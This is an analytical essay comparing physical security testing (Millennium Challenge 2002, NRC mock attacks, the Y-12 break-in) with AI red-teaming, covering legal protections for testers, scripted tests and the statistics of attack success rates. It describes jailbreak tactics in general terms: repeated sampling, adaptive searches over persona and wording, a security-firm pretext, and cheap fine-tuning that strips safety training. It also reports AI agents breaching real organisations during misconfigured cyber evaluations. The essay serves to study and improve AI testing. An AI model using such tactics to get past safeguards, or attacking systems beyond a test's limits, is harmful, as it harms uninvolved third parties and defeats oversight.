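Like checkpoint testers, AI red-teamers would have to choose how to design their tests, including which dangerous requests to make, whether to use the app or the API, and whether to hide a request by spreading it over many accounts. If a company reported a single detection rate for all these tests, it could raise the rate just by testing more of the easy cases, as the FAA did.

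### Permission to test

An inspector general has legal authority to test TSA, but a researcher who covertly tests an AI company may be breaking its rules. OpenAI's terms of use, for instance, forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures. The company may also close a covert tester's account, which would show that its monitoring caught the test but would inconvenience a researcher who needs the account for other work.

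The legal risk in the United States is harder to judge. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. The department wrote the policy with software flaws in mind, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who coaxes a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, and it does not stop a company from suing. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' terms of service rather than that law.

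*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also protect these researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet the researchers in advance or by offering an independent appeal after a suspension.

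For covert tests, the appeal is the better of the two protections. If the company knows which accounts belong to approved researchers, its monitoring staff can recognise them, much as the screeners recognised their colleagues. Vetting in advance could still work if the university kept the list of accounts secret until the test was over. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also asks companies not to retaliate against independent evaluators, but this covers evaluators the company has given access, so it would do little to protect someone posing as a customer.

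Companies have reason to be wary of a broad promise. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model to attack about 30 organisations. They had persuaded the model to help by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm testing defences. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, criminals would make the same claim. A sealed list avoids this problem because the company can ban any suspicious account at once and find out later whether it belonged to a tester.

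Some tests would need a change in the law as well as the company's consent. In the United Kingdom, testers could not legally check whether a model would produce images of child sexual abuse, because making such an image is a crime even in a test. In November 2025, the government proposed to let authorised developers and child-protection organisations run such tests. Testing whether a company reports threats to the police would be simpler, because testers could tell the police first, as TSA's inspectors do on the morning of every test.

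## Scripts, exclusions and safety limits in government red teams

Permission to attack a system usually comes with conditions. Testers may not injure anyone or crash a network in use, and sometimes the organisers need them to lose by a certain date.

In a free-play exercise, the red team may do anything possible with the weapons and people it is assumed to have. In a scripted exercise, the organisers fix some of the moves, or the outcome, in advance. Slate reported that many military war games are scripted and fewer are free play.

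An exercise in which the opponent acts freely can support a claim about who would win against an opponent of that kind, while a scripted exercise can show only whether people can carry out a task, such as planning a landing in two days. A scripted fire drill is a reasonable test of how quickly people evacuate, but it isn't evidence that the building won't burn. It is misleading to start scripting an exercise halfway through and then cite the result as if the opponent had been free throughout.

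### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Millennium Challenge, a war game that US Joint Forces Command ran from July 24 to August 15, 2002. It cost $250 million and combined computer simulations with live manoeuvres by some of its 13,500 participants. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force (Blue) faced a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf (Red). The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces could use superior information to win quickly.

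Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue commander. He described the game in a secret report, the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon declassified part of the report eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

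Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept anything he sent electronically, so he used couriers for sensitive messages and had control towers signal aircraft with flashing lights. His subordinates knew his intentions well enough to act without further orders. On July 26 he rehearsed an air attack over land, with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and saw no reaction from Blue. Blue's ultimatum to him was due to expire the next morning. When a second group of Blue's amphibious ships came through the strait, he decided to strike first, with aircraft, ships and missiles. The National Security Archive says that Red launched attacks from commercial ships, among other unconventional means, and defeated the battle group in ten minutes.

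A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare worked out the damage from the simulation and counted several major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The game's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper's report, they had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

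### How the organisers limited the red team

Some limits on Red were in place before the game began, and others were added after the attack. Van Riper listed them with the organisers' reasons and his estimate of how much each limit would affect an assessment of the command's ideas.

| What Red could not do | Reason the organisers gave | Effect, in Van Riper's view |
|---|---|---|
| Start a major attack between 9 pm and 9 am | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
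| Hinder Blue's deployment in the weeks before the game | Blue could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
| Shoot down an airliner carrying Blue's troops | The computer handling the deployment could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
| Use chemical weapons | Out of character for the rogue commander; later, Blue's response would be too highly classified | Significant |
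| Follow its own commander's decisions after July 29 | Blue was not ready for its landings, which had to match live events | Very significant |

The last limit was that the game became scripted. From July 29, the exercise director sent instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red's air-defence crews were to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and to switch them off if that failed. In August, Blue realised it could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find the rogue commander, and the controllers scripted his location each day from August 5 until his planned death on August 9.

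Van Riper stopped commanding Red partway through. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) mentions reports that he withdrew in protest at what he saw as a determination to rig the game. This fits his own report, which says he no longer had a command to exercise. He objected more to how the result was used than to losing, and doubted that anyone could assess a concept with scripted events.

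Van Riper gives another example that is worse than the refloated fleet. Blue planned a special forces raid on a terrorist group, and its commander presented the plan as a sign that "operational net assessment" worked. This was the command's new method of analysing an enemy as a system, using a large database. Van Riper says the information for the raid came from the controllers, who linked it to the database afterwards. If he is right, the commander credited the method with intelligence it had not produced.

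A scripted exercise can still reveal weaknesses in the side the script favours. Blue could not find one man or take four islands even with the controllers' help, which is decent evidence of a flaw in Blue, the simulation or the design of the game.

### The organisers' defence

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a press briefing that September (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said he had brought in Van Riper because he was controversial, and that much of what Van Riper said was valid from Red's point of view. But Kernan thought Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise between two sides, when it was primarily an experiment to test the command's ideas. Kernan also regretted having used the words "free play".

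Kernan's best argument for restricting Red was that the schedule left him little flexibility. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and the organisers had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere. Kernan could do neither, so letting Red use the weapons would have wasted the troops' time without testing much.

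This is a good reason to go ahead with the landing, but it doesn't justify leaving the chemical attack out of the result. The controllers could have recorded that Red would have delayed the landing, then gone ahead with the landing anyway as training.

Kernan also had a serious objection to the sinking of the fleet. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation put their virtual counterparts in the same place, although the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept attacking civilian traffic. A separate fault stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Van Riper's naval expert corrected for this by removing every hit from such missiles, which saved only one ship. His correction did not account for the fleet's position or the defences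 that had been switched off, so the number of ships sunk is a poor estimate of how many would have been lost in a war.

Blue's surprise is better evidence because it came before any missile was fired. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, had watched both sides prepare. He told reporters that Blue's commander had sensed the attack coming but that the commander's staff "had absolutely no idea". Operational net assessment was supposed to warn them. Kernan said that neither this method nor "effects-based operations", the plan to combine military force with other kinds of pressure, was ready. Despite the scripted victory, the command put forward only two of its four main concepts.

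Kernan "emphatically" denied that the organisers had preconceived anything. But the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* acknowledges that his command constrained Red until the end state was scripted, which ensured Blue's victory. The report also calls the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". That may be a fair description of the staff work. Blue's commander kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft and lost contact for only about 15 minutes, a useful result regardless of who chose the enemy's moves. But Blue's victory is no evidence that the concepts would beat an enemy who was free to respond.

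Umpires in war games often refloat a sunk fleet, because otherwise thousands of people would have to go home early. This does harm when people forget the first result. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in a game that sank several of their carriers. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle, and the real battle went much as the game had.

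Van Riper's list would be a good model for any red-team report because it gives each limit, the reason for it and its likely effect on the conclusion. But his ratings need a second opinion, because he called them subjective and had seen the game only from Red's side. For example, he complained that Blue had made almost no attempt at propaganda. The controllers later told him that Blue had made many attempts, but the material had never reached Red.

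### Cyber red teams in the US military

The Pentagon's cyber red teams rarely have to follow a script, but they work under tight limits. GAO's 2018 review of weapon tests described one team that had only 41 hours and another that was barred from a contractor's network, which shows how much these limits can leave out. Some limits are reasonable, since a team that has broken into a network in daily use can't be allowed to shut it down to prove that it could. Controllers may instead hand the defenders a card saying that a system has failed, which tests the defenders' response but not whether the attack would have worked.

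The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office, has also questioned whether the teams are good enough. After more than 50 assessments in fiscal 2018, it found a continuing gap between their capabilities and those of the most advanced real attackers, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk described a DOT&E report that found red teams were having more trouble getting into some systems. The office still found weaknesses that could endanger missions and estimated that improvements in defenses were not outpacing foreign attackers. Red teams can have more trouble because defenses have improved, but also because they had less time or had lost their best people.

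Unrepaired weaknesses matter more because testers are scarce. A March 2020 follow-up audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that military organisations had not consistently fixed the weaknesses that red teams reported, including some from an audit published in 2012. The department also had no unified way to prioritise red-team missions. GAO's 2018 review cited a test report in which only one of 20 previously identified weaknesses had been corrected. A team that can get in through a known weakness has little need to look for new ones, so a second test may teach the defenders almost nothing.

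More recent evidence mostly concerns missing tests. In its fiscal 2025 entry on US Cyber Command's main collection of systems for cyber operations, DOT&E reported that it had too little data to judge whether the systems could keep working under cyberattack. It repeated recommendations from the two previous years and asked for regular dedicated testing from fiscal 2026.

The office has meanwhile lost staff. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes a GAO review of the cuts, which eliminated two of the office's directorates. But the office set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of its other units, so the cuts may have hurt cyber testing less than the rest of its work.

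### Rubber guns, lasers and time-outs

Mock attackers at a nuclear plant cannot fire real bullets or blow up a real pump, so someone has to decide what would have happened. In the NRC's exercises of the 1990s, both sides generally carried rubber guns, and controllers employed by the plant judged who had been shot. GAO cites one exercise in which the controllers could not tell when anyone had "fired" or whether a shot had hit. A few exercises used laser equipment, and an inspection report on one said the equipment reproduced some of the stress of a gunfight.

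Lasers make the scoring more objective but not perfect, since a leaf can block a beam where a bullet would pass through. Mock weapons also can't show whether a guard would hesitate to kill someone. A guard who readily fires a laser at a colleague may be slower to fire a rifle at a stranger. NRC officials worried that guards might hesitate because state laws differed on when they could use deadly force. In 7 of the 80 inspections GAO reviewed, guards misunderstood or misapplied the NRC's guidance when inspectors presented them with situations that might call for deadly force.

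Organisers also stop the action for safety or to sort out a simulation. NRC staff acknowledged in February 2026 that simulations and time-outs can skew the result. Which side benefits depends on who was winning. A pause probably helps the guards more often, because an assault relies on speed and surprise, but it can also help attackers who were about to be surrounded. The staff preferred two exercises per inspection to one partly because a single exercise may end quickly and give too much weight to its artificial elements.

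According to CBS News, the industry defended limits on realism in general with the same safety argument it made for advance notice. But that argument is irrelevant to the choice between rubber guns and lasers, because neither can kill anyone.

### What AI testers may not do

Testing an attack on an AI system requires much less simulation than a force-on-force exercise, because a message that gets past a filter in a test would also get past the same filter in ordinary use. The harm still has to be estimated, since no responsible tester will grow a pathogen to find out whether the model's instructions work. Instead, an expert or a program reads the answer and estimates how dangerous it is, much as the controllers in force-on-force exercises estimated who had been shot.

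AI tests can also be scripted. Many developers run a fixed list of harmful requests against each new model. This works well for checking whether an update has made the model worse at refusing those requests, but it is a poor predictor of how the model will respond when someone rewords a request after each refusal. The results predict this even less well if the developer has trained the model on the list.

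Human testers can improvise, but some topics are off limits. British law, for example, prohibited testing whether models could generate images of child sexual abuse. Secrecy can also be an obstacle, because much of the information needed to judge an answer about nuclear weapons is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, whose staff are allowed to know the right answers.

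Testers may also lack a tool that attackers have. Outside testers often get only a chat window, while paying customers may be able to fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to remove much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model. Developers have had three years to respond, so we can infer little about current models from that price. But a tester with only a chat window could have spent months on that model without learning that fine-tuning could remove its safety training.

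### What to infer about an untested route

A regulator who reads that a red team found no weakness should keep roughly the same opinion of any route the team could not try. Suppose an AI system has two routes of attack, each with an independent 30% chance of a serious weakness. The chance of at least one weakness is 51%. If a perfect red team tests one route and finds nothing, the chance falls to 30%, and more testing of that route cannot lower it.

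A company that defends one route well has probably taken some care over the other, which justifies slightly more confidence in the untested route. However, attackers will favour that route if they know which it is. A developer that publishes its test rules in detail helps regulators interpret the result but may also help criminals plan.

How much an excluded route matters depends on why it was excluded. If attackers would first have to steal the model's weights, and the company guards them well, leaving that route out of a test of its chat service weakens the test little. If only the tester faces the obstacle, such as a contract, a budget or a law that criminals ignore, the regulator should ask who else has tested the route. If nobody has, the report should say so next to the result, as Van Riper did with his chemical weapons.

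### When the target is real

Lifting the limits also creates risks, as AI developers found in 2026. In some tests, a model is told to break into computers, which should be simulated and cut off from the internet. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The same month, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

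These incidents are the closest AI equivalent to using live ammunition in a drill. The people harmed had not agreed to take part and, unlike the guards at a nuclear plant, did not know a test was under way. The incidents also set back testing. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

The incidents prove that these models could break into real systems, whereas success against a simulated system can only suggest that they could. They are weaker evidence of what the models would do outside a test. A model told to attack a practice target may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Its behaviour is then clearer evidence of poor containment than of a willingness to harm strangers.

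Developers should seal such tests off from the internet, even though this makes them less realistic. A sealed network leaves out most of what a real attacker could reach, and a model may recognise it as a test. Testers can recover some of the realism by building larger and more convincing imitations, which takes money and time. They should not do so by connecting the test to the internet and relying on the model to stay within the test's limits.

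## What a pass, a failure or a success rate measures

A single mock attack supports only a weak conclusion, even if the attackers are skilled, the guards are unwarned and nothing is scripted. If the guards win, it may be because they almost always do, or because they were lucky that night. Telling these apart takes repeated exercises, and a nuclear plant has very few.

### How little one win rules out

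Let p be the chance that a site loses a mock attack of a certain kind. If the attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in the next, the site wins n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the site has won all n attacks, and let p be its chance of losing any one attack. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made this record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

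When a site defeats all n attacks against it, the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability p that an attack succeeds is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. After one win the bound is 95%, because a site that loses to 19 attacks out of 20 would still win one in 20. After two wins it is about 78%. For large n it is roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

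| Attacks won, with none lost | 95% upper bound on the chance of losing an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The bound is the worst case the record allows, and a best guess would be lower. Someone who initially considered every value of p equally likely would, after one win, put the chance of losing the next attack at one in three. The NRC also knows a good deal about each plant's fences, guards and training, which may justify more confidence, but that confidence comes from other inspections rather than from the exercise.

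A plant must win 29 exercises in a row to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate below 10%. The NRC's staff had recommended two exercises in each three-year inspection cycle, but in April 2026 the commissioners kept the number at one, according to Safford's memorandum. At that rate, 29 exercises would take 87 years, and the plant would have replaced its guards several times by then.

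The formula also overstates the evidence if the exercises are not independent. Two exercises in the same week involve much the same guards, buildings and defence plan. If the second result always matched the first, two wins would be no more evidence than one. Varying the scenario helps, since otherwise both exercises may test the same narrow line of attack.

The bound also does not apply to real attackers unless the exercises are representative of what they would do. Suppose a site always defeats nine of ten possible plans of attack and always loses to the tenth. If exercise planners choose among the ten at random, the site will lose about 10% of the exercises, but a terrorist who has studied the site will choose the tenth plan and win.

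A single loss proves that a weakness exists, but it is a poor measure of how often the defence fails, since a site that loses only one attack in 20 could happen to lose the one that was tested. Estimating that rate takes a larger sample, such as the 70 airport tests of which screeners reportedly failed 67.

### Three thousand failed attempts

Testers can attack an AI system thousands of times, so they can bound the attack success rate much more tightly than physical security tests allow. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

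However, a real attacker can make 3,000 attempts too. If the chance of success per attempt is at the bound, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the bound was defined as the rate at which all 3,000 attempts would fail with a probability of only 5%. The same is true for any number of attempts, so a clean record can't rule out that an attacker as persistent as the testers would very probably get through.

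This is again the worst case. A calculation that starts by assuming every success rate is equally likely puts the attacker's chance at about 50%, which is still alarming if one success yields usable instructions for a weapon.

To bring the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success down to 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make, or about 175,000 here. That is too many prompts for human experts to send, though a program could. The company could instead limit the attacker's attempts. If account monitoring stops him after 200 in total, the original 3,000 failures put the upper bound on his chance of success at 18%. A filter that looks barely adequate on its own may therefore be quite good with monitoring, provided that the attacker can't just open more accounts.

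An average success rate does not show how much retries will help. Suppose two systems each answer 1% of harmful requests on the first try. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of working on each try, while in the second, 1% of requests always work and the rest never do. After 100 tries at each request, an attacker would have answers to about 63% of them from the first system but only 1% from the second.

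Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a milder version of this in two older open models from Meta's Llama 2 family. They sent each of 100 harmful prompts 49 times under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness. Many prompts became less likely to work on a given try, while others went from almost no chance of working to a small one, which is enough for someone who keeps trying.

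All of this assumes that the attacker merely repeats himself, but one who learns from each refusal does much better. Suppose a jailbreak needs the right persona, the right wording and the right language, with ten options for each. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, so 30 guesses have about a 3% chance of success. But if the model's replies reveal when any one of the three is right, the attacker can find them one at a time in at most 30 tries.

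Defences that passed fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. A bound from 3,000 prepared prompts therefore holds only for someone who sends similar prompts and ignores the replies, and few serious attackers are likely to do that.

### How the NRC scored its exercises

Until 2026, the NRC put each force-on-force exercise into one of four categories. In an effective exercise, the guards successfully carried out the defence plan the agency had approved. In a marginal one, the guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it before being stopped. The NRC called an exercise ineffective if the plant failed to show that it could carry out its plan effectively, and indeterminate if something had skewed the result too badly for the agency to judge it.

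The guards could win an exercise and still get an indeterminate result. One of the NRC's examples is a team that stops the attackers with methods that the plan did not anticipate or that contradict the guards' training. Withholding credit makes sense, since another shift might not improvise as well.

The NRC's reports to Congress give these results, mostly for power plants but with a few exercises at fuel facilities.

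| Year | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 127 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Five of the 140 exercises, or about 4%, were ineffective. Counting the marginal and indeterminate exercises as failures too raises the figure to 9%. In 2024 the NRC recorded no ineffective exercises, but it could not determine the outcome of four, more than in the other three years combined.

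The failure rate also depends on whether one counts exercises or inspections. An inspection normally included two exercises, so if the five ineffective exercises took place at different sites, about 7% of inspections had a failure. This fits the NRC's statement in its 2022 report that ineffective exercises occurred once or twice per 20 inspections. It also roughly fits the claim in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) that 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year.

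Older figures use the more demanding count, in which a plant fails an inspection if it loses any of its mock attacks. Lyman reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed, or 47%. GAO's failure rates, 22% for plants that had prepared and 54% for those that had not, use the same count. A plant that loses one attack in five would fail 36% of inspections with two attacks and 59% of those with four. The 47% should therefore be compared with the recent 7% rather than the 4%, and even that comparison is rough. The fall is still large, but the attackers and the rules have changed as well as the guards.

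Some of the NRC's counts are hard to interpret. In 2023 the NRC included a repeat inspection among its effective results, so a plant that failed and later passed could be counted as both a failure and a success. The 2021 figures are inconsistent. The NRC reported 19 outcomes, 17 of them effective, but because of the pandemic it had run only 12 exercises at power plants and two at a fuel facility. Six more plants had limited drills, which according to the same report received no outcome. Since 19 matches the total number of inspections, the NRC may have counted the six drills as effective. If it did, the correct count was 12 effective out of 14.

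An ineffective exercise also had mild consequences. Every one from 2018 to 2025 led to a "Green" finding, the NRC's lowest grade, which denotes very low security significance. The grade makes more sense as a description of the NRC's response than of the exercise, because the attackers may have destroyed a whole target set, yet a Green finding needs no further action once the plant has corrected the problem.

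### The decision to drop the labels

In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed to stop calling exercises effective or ineffective. They argued that the terms had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over how scenarios were planned. They also thought it wrong to treat a lost exercise as a violation in itself, since artificial conditions can skew the result. Plants would still have to record and correct any weaknesses they found, and inspectors would check the corrections on routine visits. The industry welcomed the change, and the commissioners approved it in April.

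The staff themselves raised the main objection, which is that without violations for the outcome of an exercise, people might think plants were less accountable for fixing what went wrong. The public record would also shrink, because the NRC would no longer have formal outcomes to put in its annual report. Congress will still receive an unclassified report describing the results of each evaluation, as federal law requires, but the NRC presumably won't be able to extend its yearly count of ineffective exercises, which it has charted back to 2018.

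The staff have a good point about individual plants, because one win or loss is weak evidence about a plant's security, and a manager who expects a penalty will argue about the scenario instead of learning from it.

The labels were much more useful for judging the industry as a whole. Five failures in 140 exercises give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 8% for the failure rate, which is narrow enough to reveal a serious decline within a few years. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they saw significant declines in the plants' performance, but such declines will be harder to see without a consistent score.

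The NRC could have stopped issuing violations and still had inspectors record whether the attackers reached a target set, how long it took and what they destroyed. Its public defence of the new process refers to what it takes "to properly judge a plant's ability to stop a realistic attacking force" (NRC, 2026). If inspectors are still going to make that judgement, recording it in a standard form would take little extra work. The staff estimated that the change saves about two hours of documentation per case.

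### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

AI testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under the test's scoring rule. That rule can affect the rate more than the system being tested does, so comparing the rates of two systems, or of the same system before and after a repair, can be misleading.

Testers don't agree on what counts as an attempt. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the published rate is usually the share of goals that the attackers achieved, such as getting instructions for a phishing website. Testers may try once for each goal or hundreds of times. In their example, a paper by Huang and colleagues reported that a new method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. The testers generated 392 answers to each prompt with the new method and scored the most promising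 one, but generated only one answer with the established method. A prompt with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so much of the gap may come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and her co-authors liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

They also tested the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, sent each one 50 times to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88%. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little, but much of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may have come from repeated attempts.

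The choice of prompts can also distort the rate. Chu and colleagues meant each of their 160 prompts to violate an AI company's usage policy, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They reported success rates of over 80% on OpenAI's models for prompts about political activities. When Chouldechova and her co-authors read the ten prompts in that category, they found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Models should answer harmless questions, so the 80% is little evidence of bad safeguards.

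The judge that decides whether each answer counts as a success is often another AI model, and it makes mistakes. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × a + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and her co-authors give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. For the first system, the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. For the second, it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference. They also mention a real case in which judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1, an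 older Anthropic model, for harmful behaviour, an error that was rare with other models.

The judge's mistakes matter even more when successes are rare. Suppose an attack really works once in 1,000 tries, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the apparent successes will be false. A person can check the apparent successes, but the ones the judge missed are much harder to find because they are hidden among thousands of refusals. If the judge misses half of all successes, 3,000 attempts without a recorded success put an upper bound of 0.2% on the true rate, rather than 0.1%.

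Chouldechova and her co-authors recommend making two rates comparable by defining in advance the attackers' goals, what they may do and what counts as success, and then reporting the judge's errors separately for each system. This definition would serve some of the same purposes as a design basis threat. They accept that testers who only want to find examples of bad behaviour don't need such a definition.

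### The break-in at Y-12

A real attack would be the best check on the results of a mock one. Something close to a real attack happened on July 28, 2012, at Y-12, the nuclear weapons site where guards had seen their tests in advance in 2003. Before dawn, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. They splashed blood on the walls, painted slogans and hammered at the concrete.

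Sensors at Y-12 had detected the intruders, but a camera that should have shown them was broken, and false alarms were common. Guards who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work. Before the intrusion, Y-12 had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the United States, and its contractors had generally received good ratings.

The break-in does not prove that those ratings were wrong about everything. The activists were unarmed, so nobody learned whether the guards could have won a gunfight. But the break-in happened on an ordinary night, and it showed that nobody had repaired the camera and that guards had stopped taking alarms seriously. A force-on-force exercise is a poor test of either problem, because every guard expects an attack that night and will believe the first alarm.

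Real attacks are too rare to show how well exercises predict their outcomes. No terrorist squad has ever stormed an American nuclear power plant. If one did and the guards won, the upper bound on their chance of losing would be 95%, the same as after winning a single exercise.

The absence of attacks is also hard to interpret. Lyman recalls that, according to the 9/11 Commission, al Qaeda considered crashing a plane into a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it partly because it thought the airspace was protected. The airspace was not protected, so the plant's record of never having been attacked was partly due to al Qaeda's mistake.

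### AI misuse reports as a check

People misuse AI systems far more often than they attack nuclear plants, and some companies publish reports on the misuse they detect. These reports could show whether red teams find the methods that real attackers use.

Suppose a red team found 20 working jailbreaks, and the company later caught real users trying ten methods that had already worked at the time of the test. If four of those ten were on the red team's list, the red team had found about 40% of the methods in use. That would suggest about 50 working methods in all, of which the red team missed about 30.

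Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two catches are independent. Red teams and monitoring staff probably both notice the most obvious jailbreaks, so the overlap between their findings will be too large and the estimate of missed jailbreaks too low. The company would also have to count users who tried a jailbreak after engineers had blocked it. Otherwise the jailbreaks the red team found would be missing from the monitoring data, and the company would underestimate the share that the team had found.

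Published reports of AI misuse are not yet good enough for such a calculation. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to describe. They also rarely say how many similar attempts their safeguards stopped, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. For the worst kinds of misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, AI testers have the same problem as the NRC, because there are fortunately too few cases to calculate a rate.

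Individual cases can still be informative. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had got its model's help by posing as a security firm, which showed that this pretext could work outside a test. A company that reports such a case could also say whether its red team had already tried the same method, and with what result. If the team had tried it and failed, the test was probably flawed, and if nobody had tried it, there was a gap in what the team covered.

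## Who controls the test and what happens to its findings

A company that admits its red team missed a method is publishing evidence against its own test. Few organisations do this willingly, so it matters who runs a test, who sees the result and who can require action. Critics of the nuclear industry go further and argue that people will put pressure on a testing programme that embarrasses them. The NRC's exercises are a good case for checking this claim because the agency has cancelled, restored and redesigned them since 1998, and much of the paperwork is public.

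### The cancellation of 1998

The programme had three people and $90,000 a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998). They had visited 57 sites since 1991 and had 11 left when NRC managers decided to end the exercises. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the visiting team, objected in August 1998 through the agency's formal procedure for staff dissent. Nine colleagues signed a memo supporting him, but the exercises stopped on September 30.

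The newspaper reported the cancellation on November 3. Richard Rosano, the acting head of the NRC's security branch, told the paper there were no plans to resume the mock attacks. The next day the NRC (1998) said it was "misleading" to say that the agency had eliminated its only programme for testing whether plants could repel terrorists, because other inspections continued. The agency did not mention in its statement that the exercises had stopped five weeks earlier. On November 10 the chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, told the staff to restore them, starting with the 11 untested sites (NRC, 1998).

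Publicity saved the programme within a week, after Orrik's objection had been inside the agency for three months without doing so. The formal procedure might never have saved it. An internal panel finished reviewing the dissents on November 4 and recommended ending the exercises until the NRC had sorted out its rules.

### Did 27 plants lose?

Lyman counted 27 failures among those 57 plants and describes each as a simulated meltdown. The figure is well sourced, because the Los Angeles Times took the same 47% failure rate from Orrik's own memo. But in a May 1999 letter to Representative Edward Markey, the NRC's chairman wrote that the teams had found weaknesses at 27 plants, and that only "some" of these involved failing to keep attackers away from vital equipment.

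GAO's figures can be used to check Lyman's count. GAO counted 80 inspections up to September 2001, and in 29 of them the plant lost at least one mock attack. If 57 of the inspections took place before the cancellation, 23 came after it. By Lyman's count, 27 of the first 57 ended in a loss, which leaves only two losses among the last 23. The failure rate would have had to fall from 47% to 9%.

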